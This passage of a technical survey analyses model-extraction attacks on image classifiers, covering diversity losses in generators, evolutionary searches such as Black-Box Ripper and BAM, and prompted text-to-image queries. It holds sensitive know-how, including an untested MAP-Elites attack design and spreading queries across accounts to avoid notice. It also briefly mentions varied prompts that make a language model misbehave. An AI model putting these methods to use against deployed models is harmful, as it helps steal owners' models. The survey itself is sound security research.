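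The only other component DisGUIDE tested was a step that turns one in eight generated images grey. It added 0.1 points with soft labels and 2.4 with hard labels, where the uncertainty was about 2 points either way. DisGUIDE does not report runs without the disagreement loss, without the diversity loss or without any replay, so its results do not show how much each contributes.

Later attacks choose more carefully what to replay. When the store for a class is full, CaBaGE tends to discard the images that are easiest for the clones to classify. Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues also meant its eight generators to protect against mode collapse, since one bad generator can no longer spoil the whole batch. However, no loss term directly compares the generators' images, so several generators could still produce nearly the same image of a cat. Yuan and colleagues keep every generated image, alter old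 ones until the clone's predictions become uncertain, and send the altered versions to the victim. The clone therefore trains on old regions again, but unlike ordinary replay, this uses queries.

### Spreading images within a class

SCME, the attack by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, directly compares the images in a batch using the intra-class diversity loss defined earlier. This is a contrastive loss, adapted from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one photograph and dissimilar features to different photographs. SCME uses only the second objective, training the generator to produce images whose features differ from one another.

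The loss gives more weight to more similar pairs, but the difference is modest. With cosine similarity, a pair of feature vectors pointing the same way gets e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of a pair at right angles. Contrastive learning usually divides the similarity by a small number called the temperature, which would increase this difference, but SCME's published formula has no temperature. The cosine is also flat at its maximum, so if a generator has collapsed so far that every image has identical features, the loss is at its highest but its derivative is zero. The loss can therefore discourage collapse but may not be able to reverse a complete one.

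A second term is meant to spread the images over the classes, but the paper describes it in two incompatible ways. In the text, the attacker draws random target labels and trains the generator to match them, which would produce a balanced set of clear images. The formula instead rewards high entropy in each single prediction, which favours ambiguous images. (The diversity formula printed for MetaDFME, discussed below, also averages over single images, although its text describes the entropy of the batch average.) In the histogram described earlier, most of the images from the rival attack EBFA counted as "deer", while SCME's were spread much more evenly, which suggests that the balancing worked. The histogram cannot show which version of the term was responsible, or whether the contrastive loss helped.

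SCME trains its generator to spread the images out, then blends them with Mixup before querying the victim. Blending lowered the boundary value, as described earlier, but it also brings the images closer together. For independent images blended with weights λ and 1 − λ, it multiplies the average squared distance from the centre of the set by λ² + (1 − λ)², which is 0.5 for an equal blend.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues judged the clones mainly by how often adversarial examples built on them fooled the victim. The table gives success rates with soft labels, counting any wrong class as a success. The examples were made with PGD, a standard method that alters an image in many small steps. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes.

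| Dataset | Query limit | EBFA | SCME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20,000 | 48.5% | 82.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20,000 | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 85.1% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100,000 | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 250,000 | 78.3% | 96.3% |

SCME did much worse when the attack required the victim to predict a particular wrong class. Its success rate was 10.0% on MNIST and 15.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.6% and 69.1% for EBFA. An image can leave its own class in many directions, but moving it into a chosen class requires the clone to have the boundary with that class roughly right. The high rates in the table are therefore poor evidence that the clones were accurate. An ablation that also tracked accuracy found that the contrastive loss and Mixup worked best together, but the results appear only as curves.

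In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei and colleagues (2024) spread images more selectively, in an attack on victims that return only hard labels. One loss moves images towards the clone's decision boundary. Another pushes images of the same class apart, so that they spread along the boundary instead of gathering at one point. They designed the attack in response to methods that generate images the clone classifies confidently. A clone can agree with the victim on all such images and still classify real photographs differently.

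With 30,000 queries, their clone reached 43.86% on CIFAR-10. DisGUIDE's clone reached 87.9%, but with 8 million hard-label queries, and CaBaGE's was still at 26.0% after 250,000. The set-ups differ, so these results are only roughly comparable. In their ablation, the boundary loss alone gave the worst result, 23.1%. This fits the examples from active learning, in which a learner that queries only near its current boundary misses whole regions. With so few answers, the clone's boundary is also likely to be badly wrong.

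### Diversity over time

A generator can produce varied batches and still cause trouble if those batches change too quickly. In 2022, *MEGA* described how competition between generator and clone makes the clone's accuracy swing, and proposed that the two networks cooperate instead. Nguyen and colleagues kept the competition in MetaDFME, and tried to slow the drift of the images with meta-learning, which trains a network so that a few further steps will adapt it to a new task. Each round is treated as a new task:

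1. The attacker copies the stored generator and trains the copy for two steps on clone disagreement and class diversity.
2. The stored generator, with parameters θ, moves part of the way towards the copy's parameters θ̂, following θ ← θ + ε(θ̂ − θ).
3. The copy makes the queries. The clones learn from the victim's answers and from replayed ones, and the attacker discards the copy.

The stored generator is a running average of past copies. It should keep the features that were useful in many rounds, while each copy adds features that the current clones handle poorly.

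Nguyen and colleagues divided each attack's query budget into quarters and averaged the clone's accuracy within each quarter. DisGUIDE and MetaDFME had budgets of 10 million hard-label queries, and DFME had a budget of 30 million soft-label queries.

| Part of the budget | DFME, CIFAR-10 | DisGUIDE, CIFAR-10 | MetaDFME, CIFAR-10 | DFME, CIFAR-100 | DisGUIDE, CIFAR-100 | MetaDFME, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
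| 0–25% | 22.9% | 41.9% | 54.4% | 8.6% | 12.9% | 21.8% |
| 25–50% | 46.6% | 61.2% | 76.4% | 18.6% | 27.4% | 45.4% |
| 50–75% | 54.3% | 73.4% | 81.5% | 22.2% | 38.2% | 53.5% |
| 75–100% | 57.0% | 80.9% | 83.0% | 23.4% | 46.5% | 55.5% |

MetaDFME learns much faster than DisGUIDE, but its lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 15 points in the second quarter to 2 in the last. Its accuracy also varies less after the first quarter. The published 95% intervals for the third quarter are ±0.80 points for DisGUIDE and ±0.25 for MetaDFME, but these describe the average over the quarter, while an attacker stops at one moment. If the intervals come from the roughly 49 accuracy checks in each quarter, a single check typically deviates from that average by about 2.9 points for DisGUIDE and 0.9 for MetaDFME.

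#### Why the attacker cannot pick the best checkpoint

An attacker can save checkpoints (copies of the clone) during training, but has no real test images for choosing between them. Agreement with the victim on newly generated queries is not a reliable substitute. The generator is constantly trained to make images on which the clones fail, so agreement can fall when the generator improves, even if the clone has not become worse. Old queries would make a steadier test, but a good score on them does not guarantee a good score on photographs.

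How much this harms the attack depends on the set-up. The low point of 51.4% in the DisGUIDE run described earlier came in the third quarter of the budget, where DisGUIDE averaged 73.4%, so the drop was unusually deep. In DisGUIDE's own hard-label experiments on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy during a run averaged 88.9% and the final accuracy 87.9%, so stopping at the best moment would have gained one percentage point on average. Those experiments matched the victim's pixel range to the generator's and lowered the clones' learning rate late in the attack, and either could have reduced the swings.

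#### Does meta-learning explain the gain?

Nguyen and colleagues measured how steady the accuracy was, but not how much the images changed from round to round. They also do not determine which features the stored generator retains. Their most useful test varies how many steps each copy trains for on CIFAR-10.

| Training steps per copy | Final accuracy | Duration (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 3.7 |
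| 2 | 85.2% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 83.2% | 6.5 |

With one step, updating the stored generator amounts to ordinary training with a smaller step size, and the result is close to DisGUIDE's 81.8%. A second step adds 4.2 points, which supports the meta-learning explanation. With five steps, the gain is only half as large, perhaps because the copies drift too far towards whatever is currently difficult. If these are single runs, a difference of 2 points could also be due to chance.

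### What each objective rewards

The objectives differ in whether a generator could satisfy them without producing varied images.

| Objective | Used in | What it rewards | Can one repeated image satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class entropy | DFMS-HL, DB-DFMS and, as a second term, DisGUIDE | Balance between classes | Yes, if the clone finds it wholly ambiguous |
| Disagreement between victim and clone | MAZE, DFME | Difficulty for the current clone | Yes |
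| Disagreement between two clones | DisGUIDE, CaBaGE, MetaDFME | Images on which at least one clone is wrong | Yes |
| Contrastive loss | SCME | Differences between all images in a batch, as the clone sees them | No |
| Boundary loss with same-class spreading | Pei and colleagues | Difficulty, with differences inside each class | No |
| Averaging of past generators | MetaDFME | Stability from round to round | Yes, a generator that never changes is perfectly stable |

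Replay trains the clone on a mixture of queries from many rounds, so variety accumulated over time can make up for narrow batches. Without replay, the clone's latest updates depend on the current batch, and a generator that covers the classes one after another risks making the clone forget each in turn. The two attacks that compare images directly, SCME and the one by Pei and colleagues, were tested with at most 250,000 and 30,000 queries respectively, which leaves few old rounds to draw on. Neither set of experiments tests whether spreading images within a class still helps an attack with millions of queries and a large store.

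## Evolutionary search over images

All the generators described so far learn by gradient descent, so the attacker needs derivatives from the clone model or estimates of the victim's derivatives, which take many queries. Evolutionary search needs neither. The attacker sends the victim model a batch of candidate inputs, keeps those that produced the most useful outputs, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process. Two attacks that apply this to images are Black-Box Ripper, which searches for images the victim classifies with high confidence, and BAM, which searches for images it classifies with low confidence.

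### How evolutionary search works

The population is the current batch of candidates, and each round produces a new generation. A fitness function scores every candidate, and selection keeps those with the best scores. Mutation randomly changes a copy of a surviving candidate. Elites are survivors that pass into the next generation unchanged, so the best score never gets worse. Many algorithms also use crossover, which combines parts of two candidates, but neither attack does.

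Suppose the attacker wants an image that the victim classifies as a cat, and the fitness is the victim's probability for "cat". Five random images score 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. The attacker keeps the last two as elites and adds three mutated copies, which score 0.15, 0.35 and 0.55. The next elites are the images that scored 0.40 and 0.55. The scores rise from round to round, although the attacker never finds out which pixels matter.

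Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, consider this kind of search well suited to deployed models that return only labels or scores, because it needs only fitness values. However, evaluating each candidate uses a query. If the attacker discards unselected candidates instead of training the clone on them, most of the query budget goes only toward guiding the search.

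The attacker also has to decide what to mutate. Black-Box Ripper mutates the inputs of an image generator, and BAM mutates pixels. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier would label with high confidence. Mutating pixels directly gave a median confidence of 21.6% after 20,000 generations. They then evolved small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition, and the median rose to 88.1% after 5,000 generations. The choice matters less on easier tasks. On a classifier of handwritten digits, mutating pixels was enough to reach 99.99% confidence within 50 generations, with images that looked nothing like digits.

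### Black-Box Ripper: searching for confident answers

Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, first train a generator on proxy images and then leave it unchanged. To make one training image for the clone, the attacker follows these steps:

1. Choose one of the victim's classes at random as the target.
2. Draw 30 lists of random numbers between −3 and 3, turn each list into an image with the generator, and send the images to the victim.
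3. For each image, compute the loss Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)², where ŷᵢ is the victim's probability for class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. A lower loss means a fitter list.
4. If the best loss is below 0.02, stop. Otherwise keep the 10 best lists as elites, draw 20 copies from them at random, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every number in the copies, and query the victim with the new images.
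5. After at most 10 rounds of step 4, give the best image and its soft label to the clone.

A loss of 0.02 corresponds to a confidence of 0.90 in the target class if one other class gets all the remaining probability, and about 0.87 if nine other classes share it equally. The clone trains on batches of 64 such images, using cross-entropy.

A full search queries the victim model on up to 30 + 10 × 20 = 230 images, assuming the attacker stores the elites' answers instead of querying them again. The clone trains on only one of these images. Bărbălău and colleagues aimed for accuracy and placed no limit on queries. Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024), in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, later ran the attack and counted 86 million queries on 10 Monkey Species, 410 million on Fashion-MNIST and 604 million on CIFAR-10. At 230 queries per training image, the CIFAR-10 total would produce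 2.6 million training images. Searches that reach the threshold early use fewer queries, so the true number is probably higher.

The attack depends on soft labels. With hard labels, the loss would be 0 for an image in the target class and 2 for any other, so the attacker could not tell which images outside the target class came closest to it.

The victim can assign an evolved image to the target class with high confidence even when the image doesn't look like that class. In one example, the generator was trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and the victim classified monkey species. A search for "common squirrel monkey" turned a cat into a cat surrounded by leaves and branches, which the victim classified as the monkey with 99.4% confidence. The real photographs of that species often show it on a branch. In another search, a dog's snout became a red patch, and the victim classified the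 image as a bald uakari, a monkey with a red face, with 99.98% confidence.

#### Accuracy with and without evolution

To measure the effect of the search, Bărbălău and colleagues also trained clones on random images from the same generators. The generators were GANs and a variational auto-encoder (VAE), which learns by compressing and reconstructing images.

| Victim's data (victim's accuracy) | Generator and its training images | Without evolution | With evolution | Gain (points) |
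|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, large network (94.2%) | GAN, CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 90.0% | 2.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, large network (94.2%) | VAE, CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 86.1% | 7.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network (89.9%) | GAN, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 82.2% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network (89.9%) | VAE, CIFAR-10 | 73.1% | 78.8% | 5.7 |
| 10 Monkey Species (77.4%) | GAN, celebrity faces (CelebA-HQ) | 57.3% | 69.4% | 12.1 |
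| 10 Monkey Species (77.4%) | GAN, cats and dogs | 65.0% | 71.6% | 6.6 |

Evolution helped in all six comparisons, and it helped most where random images gave the worst clones. When face images were used to clone a monkey classifier, the clone fell 20 points short, and the search recovered more than half of that gap. This pattern supports the paper's explanation that evolution reduces the mismatch between the proxy images and the victim's training data. However, each comparison was run only once, and the monkey dataset is small.

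The search makes the victim more confident in its predictions on the training images, and it also makes the classes more balanced because the attacker draws target classes at random. Without the search, a generator of faces might produce images that the victim assigns almost entirely to three or four monkey species. Random target classes would correct that imbalance even if higher confidence did not help the clone. The experimenters could have separated the two effects by training a clone on equal numbers of unevolved images from each predicted class. Without that comparison, the 12.1 points could come mostly from class balance, mostly from confidence, or from both.

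Black-Box Ripper's lead over simpler attacks comes partly from its image generator and partly from evolution. On Fashion-MNIST with the large network, querying with CIFAR-10 photographs, as in Knockoff Nets, gave 82.9%. Replacing them with random GAN images added 4.7 points, and evolution added another 2.4. On the monkey dataset, with faces as proxy data, the generator added 2.6 points and evolution added 12.1.

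### The proxy-class test

Bărbălău and colleagues also varied the number of classes in the proxy data. The victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 82.5% accuracy, and the proxy images came from 90, 40, 10 or 6 classes of CIFAR-100. They compared Black-Box Ripper with Knockoff Nets and with DeGAN, which needs access to the victim's parameters.

| Proxy classes | Knockoff Nets | DeGAN | Black-Box Ripper |
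|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.5% | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| 40 | 65.7% | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 59.5% | 69.9% |

When the number of classes fell from 90 to 6, Knockoff Nets lost 38.1 points, DeGAN lost 21.0 and Black-Box Ripper lost 9.1. The Black-Box Ripper figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.3 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

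These results suggest that variety in the proxy data matters and that evolution can make up for a lack of it. But according to the paper, the smaller proxy sets also contained classes less similar to those of CIFAR-10, so either change could have caused the loss of accuracy. The number of images fell too, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so 90 classes provide 45,000 and six provide 3,000. Knockoff Nets can query only with those photographs, while a generator can keep making new ones.

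The generators also differed. Black-Box Ripper used one type of GAN for 40 and 90 classes and another, which builds up images from low to high resolution, for 6 and 10. That may be why its accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.9% when the number of classes dropped from 40 to 10. The test did not include a version without evolution, so the table does not show how much of the resilience comes from the search and how much from having a generator at all.

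With six proxy classes, Black-Box Ripper did about as well as zero-shot knowledge distillation, which reached 69.5%. Zero-shot knowledge distillation uses no proxy images but needs full access to the victim's parameters.

### BAM: searching for undecided answers

Biton Dor and Mirsky reversed the aim. They argue that a clone trained only on confident images has too much freedom in where to place its decision boundaries, and their attack, Boundary Aware Model-extraction (BAM), looks for images on which the victim's confidence is low. It uses no generator and no proxy data:

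1. Fill the first population with images of random noise, 20,000 for small images and 10,000 for large ones.
2. Send the population to the victim, record the soft labels, and calculate each image's fitness, −max f(x), where max f(x) is the victim's highest class probability.
3. Select the fittest 30% and mutate each several times to refill the population. A mutation adds uniform noise to every pixel, up to a tenth of that pixel's current range in the population.
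4. Store the old population with its labels, and return to step 2 with the new one.
5. After the last generation, train the clone on everything stored.

BAM does not carry parents over into the next generation, so it has no elites. It doesn't need to preserve its best images, because every image sent to the victim model goes into the training set. This is also the main reason it uses so few queries. Black-Box Ripper, by contrast, discards up to 229 of every 230 outputs it gets from the victim.

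#### From two-class to many-class boundaries

On a boundary between two classes, the victim assigns each a probability of about 0.5, so the fitness is about −0.5. The fitness is about −0.33 where three classes meet and −0.1 where ten meet, which is the highest possible value for a ten-class victim. Selection therefore continues after an image reaches a boundary. If an image has probabilities of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, a mutation towards either class raises the maximum probability and lowers the fitness. A mutation that moves some probability from both to deer lowers the maximum, so the attacker selects it. Biton Dor and Mirsky observed this drift in their experiments and think it helps, because the population moves along boundaries instead of settling at one point.

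The fitness measures low confidence, which is not quite the same as closeness to a boundary. If the victim gives one class a probability of 0.28 and each of the other nine 0.08, the image is well inside the first class, because only a sizeable change would alter the victim's answer. But its fitness of −0.28 is better than the −0.5 of an image exactly on the boundary between two classes. The boundary value, which is the gap between the top two probabilities, would reverse this ranking.

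The drift may also lead away from the boundaries that matter most for accuracy. A real photograph might plausibly be either a cat or a dog, but few photographs could equally well show any of ten classes. The clone also trains on the stored early generations, which still contain images from the two-class stage. The published results don't give the accuracy of a clone trained on only early or only late generations.

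#### Queries and accuracy

The number of queries is the population size times the number of generations, including the first.

| Dataset | Population | Generations | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 20,000 | 31 | 0.62 million | 93.1% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 41 | 0.82 million | 82.5% | 74.6% |
| 10 Monkey Species | 10,000 | 141 | 1.41 million | 90.0% | 73.5% |

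In Biton Dor and Mirsky's own runs, Black-Box Ripper reached 83%, 71% and 63% on the same victims, using between 61 and 737 times as many queries. Scores for the same attack often differ between papers. BAM's clones did less well against three other victims, a LeNet, a ResNet-9 and a DenseNet, reaching 63%, 55% and 61% where the victims had 83%, 81% and 77%. BAM still came first among the attacks in that comparison, but its clones scored up to 26 points below their victims, compared with 8 points for the main CIFAR-10 victim.

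One of the paper's efficiency figures is wrong, or at least rests on an unusual way of counting. Biton Dor and Mirsky report that the attack on the monkey classifier needed 4.28 queries per image in the original dataset. That ratio would require a dataset of about 329,000 images, but 10 Monkey Species has about 1,400, so the ratio is closer to 1,000 queries per image. For CIFAR-10, the reported ratio of 16.4 is consistent with the size of the training set.

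Like Black-Box Ripper, BAM needs soft labels. If the victim returned only its top class, every image would have the same fitness and selection would be random. The victim's owner might also notice the attack, since ordinary users rarely send so many images that the model classifies with low confidence. Biton Dor and Mirsky suggest spreading the queries over several accounts, but did not test this.

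### Low confidence, high confidence or both

BAM evolves images and aims for low confidence. To separate the effects of these two choices, Biton Dor and Mirsky ran the same search with the sign of the fitness reversed, so that it favoured high confidence. They also trained clones on combinations of the low-confidence and high-confidence sets.

| Training set | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 10 Monkey Species | Queries (millions, in the same order) |
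|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence only | 86.3% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 0.62, 0.82, 1.41 |
| High confidence only | 73.9% | 73.7% | 68.3% | 0.62, 0.82, 1.41 |
| Both sets in full | 83.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 1.24, 1.64, 2.82 |
| Half of each | 83.2% | 74.4% | 60.7% | 0.64, 0.84, 1.42 |

Low confidence beat high confidence by 12.4 points on Fashion-MNIST and 5.2 points on the monkey dataset. On CIFAR-10, the difference was 1 point, about the size of the reported uncertainty.

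An even mix of images that the victim classifies with high and low confidence covers a wider range of victim answers than either set alone, but this variety did not appear to help in itself. At an equal query budget, clones trained on the mix were less accurate than those trained only on low-confidence images, by 3.1 points on Fashion-MNIST, 12.8 on the monkey dataset and an insignificant 0.3 on CIFAR-10. On the monkey dataset, the mix was also worse than high-confidence images alone. Adding the complete high-confidence set to the low-confidence set doubled the number of queries. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on the other two datasets.

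However, the half-and-half mixture's disadvantage could come from shorter searches rather than from mixing. The query counts fit two searches with half the usual number of generations each. For Fashion-MNIST, that would be two searches of 16 generations with 20,000 images per generation, or 640,000 queries. Two searches with half the population and all 31 generations would use 620,000. The mixed set therefore probably lacked images from the later generations of both searches. Biton Dor and Mirsky found that high-confidence queries are better in the first few generations and that low-confidence queries overtake them later, so halving the low-confidence search may have removed its most useful part.

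The high-confidence search also differs from Black-Box Ripper in that it rewards high confidence in any class, whereas Black-Box Ripper chooses a target class at random for every search, though Biton Dor and Mirsky treat their search as essentially the same strategy as earlier attacks that look for confident images. If noise images reach high confidence most easily in one or two classes, selection will fill the population with images from those classes, making it less diverse. The low-confidence search is partly protected from this because an uncertain prediction always involves several classes. Some of the 12.4-point difference on Fashion-MNIST could therefore come from class balance. Calculating the class entropy of the two sets would have tested this explanation without new queries, but the published results do not include it.

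Mixing confident and low-confidence images seemed to work better for fooling the victim on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples built on the clone trained with both complete sets succeeded 91.5% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and 92.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.6% and 90.4% for low-confidence images alone. The half-and-half set also did better than low-confidence images alone on Fashion-MNIST, at 90.7%, although its clone was less accurate. The authors think confident images help because the method for building adversarial examples follows the clone's gradients from an ordinary image to the boundary, so the gradients away from the boundary must also be right. On the monkey dataset, low-confidence images alone had the highest success rate, 68.7%.

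### How selection reduces variety

In both attacks, variety comes from randomness the attacker adds to the search. Neither fitness function compares images with each other, so a near-copy of a good image scores as well as a very different image that gets the same output from the victim model.

Selection can remove variety in a single round. Suppose a population contains 30 candidate images of cats. The 15 that show cats in profile get probabilities between 0.60 and 0.65 for "cat", and the 15 that show them from the front get between 0.70 and 0.75. An attacker who keeps the 10 highest-scoring images loses every profile, although profiles would have given the clone information that frontal views could not. After that, only an unusually large mutation could produce a profile again.

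Black-Box Ripper limits the damage by starting again for every training image. Each search has a new target class and 30 new random lists, so one bad search affects only one image. Its mutations are also large. On average, the root-mean-square distance between a mutated list and its parent is about 40% of the distance between two random starting lists. But the attacker cannot rule out that separate searches for the same class end in the same place. If only a small part of the generator's range gets high confidence for "bald uakari", all the searches for that class have to end there.

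NeurIPS (2020), which accepted *Black-Box Ripper*, published the reviews with the paper. One reviewer objected that the fitness function does not ensure diverse samples and that the search could collapse to certain regions. Another asked whether mutations that adapt their size, or more than ten generations, would help. Both reviewers were satisfied with the authors' reply. Bărbălău and colleagues report the accuracy of their clones but no measure of how varied the evolved images are, so the first objection remains untested.

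BAM is more exposed to the problem because it uses random starts only once. The first population consists of 20,000 independent noise images, and every later image descends from one of them. Even if the attacker chose the surviving 30% at random, only about 1,300 of the original images would still have descendants after ten rounds, and about 500 after thirty. Selection by fitness probably reduces the number further, because images with uncertain classifications tend to have children with uncertain classifications. The mutations are also smaller. If the starting noise is uniform, the distance between a child and its parent is about a seventh of the distance between two starting images.

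Keeping every generation offsets part of this loss, since the original 20,000 images stay in the training set, but new queries still add less and less information. On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved with more generations up to a point and then levelled off. Biton Dor and Mirsky explain that new boundaries are hard to find once the search has converged. They suggest restarting it from fresh noise each time, but did not test this. They also found that population size mattered more than the number of survivors, which fits the idea that starting points are valuable. However, they kept the number of rounds fixed, so a larger population also meant more queries.

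Restarts are only a partial remedy, because nothing checks whether a new starting point leads the attacker to a different result. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quality-Diversity Optimization* that independent searches from scattered starting points can arrive at the same solution, and that the resulting set will probably be less diverse than one from a search designed for diversity.

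### Searches that reward variety

Researchers in evolutionary computation have long known that selection can make a population too uniform. An early remedy was fitness sharing, which lowers the fitness of candidates in crowded regions so that isolated ones are more likely to survive. Two later approaches make variety part of the goal.

#### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed ignoring the goal and selecting candidates only for being different. They were addressing deceptive problems, in which the candidates with the best scores lead to a dead end. In a maze, for example, a robot that always moves closer to the exit may get stuck behind a wall, because the way out may first lead away from the exit. Their method, novelty search, solved such mazes in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded getting closer. It also evolved two-legged robots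 that walked further than that search did.

Novelty search compares what candidates do, not how they are built. The user chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers b(x) for each candidate x, such as the position where the robot stops. The usual novelty score is the average distance to the K nearest descriptors among those seen so far:

novelty(x) = (1/K) Σⱼ ‖b(x) − b(xⱼ)‖

This is the quantity that KNN-dist is based on, computed for one candidate at a time. A candidate scores 0 if the search has already found at least K exact copies of it.

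In an extraction attack, whether the method helped would depend on the descriptor. Pixel values would again favour noise. The victim's soft labels would favour new combinations of probabilities but might miss differences between images that receive the same output. Feature vectors would capture some of those differences. None of these descriptors guarantees that the images get closer to real photographs, as the coverage argument requires.

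#### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search combines novelty with fitness. It looks for the best candidate of every kind, where the behaviour descriptor defines the kinds. The best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced as a simpler alternative to earlier methods of this type. The user divides the range of possible descriptors into a grid of cells. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

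1. Pick a random candidate from those in the grid and mutate a copy of it.
2. Measure the copy's fitness and descriptor.
3. Find the cell that the descriptor belongs to.
4. Put the copy in that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy is fitter than the candidate already there.

Candidates compete only within their own cell. In the earlier example, with one cell for profiles and another for frontal views, the best profile would survive no matter how well the frontal views scored.

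*Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (Templier, Grillotti and colleagues, 2024) compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolution strategy on a simulated walking robot. The ordinary search used most of its trials on a few ways of walking and never tried some others. MAP-Elites spread its trials evenly and found good solutions of many kinds, but its best walker was worse than the ordinary search's. This should matter less in model extraction, where the attacker needs a good training set rather than a single best input.

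The closest precedent with an image classifier is the experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who used an early version of MAP-Elites. Each class had one cell, which held the image with the highest confidence for that class so far. A mutated image could replace the one in any cell, whatever class its parent belonged to. The final images differed a great deal across classes, although a single run often produced similar images for closely related ones, such as three kinds of lizard. Separate runs found different images for the same classes. One cell per class ensures only class coverage, so an attacker who wanted diversity within classes would need either several runs or a finer grid.

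An attacker could design a finer grid with one cell for each pair of classes, which gives 45 cells for ten classes. Each image would be assigned to the cell for its two most probable classes, and the search would prefer images on which those two probabilities are nearly equal. It would keep working on every class boundary it could find, whereas BAM lets the population drift towards whichever points are easiest to reach. The attacker could still store every answer for training, as BAM does, and use the grid only to choose parents.

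A literature search in December 2026 found no published extraction attack that uses novelty search or quality-diversity search. The survey by Dong and colleagues gives this finding only weak support, because just a few of its sentences concern model stealing. Its example of evolutionary model stealing is an attack that evolves text prompts, and it mentions quality-diversity search for a different purpose, finding varied prompts that make a language model misbehave.

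*Quality-Diversity Generative Sampling for Learning with Synthetic Data* (2023) describes the most similar method outside model extraction. It searches the inputs of an image generator, as Black-Box Ripper does, and stores the results in an archive that becomes a training set. One set of text prompts defines image quality, and another defines how the images should differ. The method queries no victim model, so only computing time limits the number of trials.

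The number of queries could be the main obstacle for an attacker. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues write that quality-diversity methods typically assume millions of trials, such as 20 million to find about 15,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. That is as many queries as DFME uses for its whole attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and more than 20 times as many as BAM uses. They also describe reducing the number by training a fast model to predict the results and testing most candidates on that model. An extraction attacker already has such a model, because the clone predicts the victim's answers and can be used without sending queries to the victim.

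## Prompting pre-trained image generators

A generator that starts from random parameters produces noise for much of the attack. Public text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion avoid this stage because they have already been trained on very large collections of captioned images. The attacker only supplies a prompt. Most of these models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt. The same prompt therefore produces a different image when the starting noise changes.

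The queries therefore look realistic from the start, and the attack needs thousands or hundreds of them instead of millions. The prompt also gives the attacker a rough label for each image, since an image made from "a photo of a cat" probably shows a cat. Variety now comes from the noise and from the wording of the prompts.

### One prompt per class

Real Guidance began as a way to make extra training images for ordinary classifiers. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns it into an extraction attack by sending its images to the victim model. Real Guidance's prompt for each class is "a photo of a {class name}". The method starts from a real photograph, but at the setting used in *Stealix*, noise replaces almost all of the photograph, so the prompt determines most of what appears.

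Hondru and Ionescu (2023), in *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*, alternate between the prompts "An image of a {class}" and "A photo of a {class}". They expect the second wording to add some variety but regard random noise as the main source. Their attack, ASPKD, generates 5,000 images per CIFAR-10 class, queries the victim with some of them, and labels each remaining image by averaging the victim's answers for the five most similar queried images. With soft labels and a small clone, the clone's agreement with the victim was 25.9% at one query per class, 43.7% at eight and 67.8% at 4,096. Labelling the unqueried images and choosing the queries carefully helped most at small budgets. With neither, agreement fell to 29.4% at eight queries per class, but changed by only one point at 512.

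Shi and colleagues use the same kind of prompt on a larger scale. They first trained their clone on 200,000 images, each labelled by its prompt, and it reached 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before any queries. When they skipped this stage, the clone reached only 47.9% with 5,000 hard-label queries. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the full attack reached 73.6% with 30 queries, so nearly all of that accuracy presumably came from the prompt labels.

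Prompt labels helped much less in ASPKD's tests, where a clone trained on 4,096 prompt-labelled images per class agreed with the victim on 52.7% of test images. Shi and colleagues used about 20,000 images per class, but also a different generator and training procedure. If the number of images explains most of the gap, varying the noise alone keeps adding useful variety well beyond the first few thousand images.

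A fixed prompt works badly when the class name does not describe the picture. EuroSAT, for example, sorts satellite images into ten land-use classes, including "River" and "Residential". "A photo of a river" typically gives a view from the bank, which looks nothing like the victim's training data. Zhuang and colleagues tried to fix this by having InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, write the prompt from the class name and a sample image. InstructBLIP added phrases such as "aerial view", but the victim classified only 8.8% of the images generated from "an aerial view of a residential area" as residential. Across all ten classes, it assigned an average of 41.0% of images to the intended class.

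Even a correct prompt can produce a narrow set of images, and common quality scores may not show this. Hondru and Ionescu report Inception Scores of 10.2 and 10.3 for their two sets of generated CIFAR-10 images, close to the 11.0 for real ones, but that score does not measure variety within a class.

### Prompts from a language model

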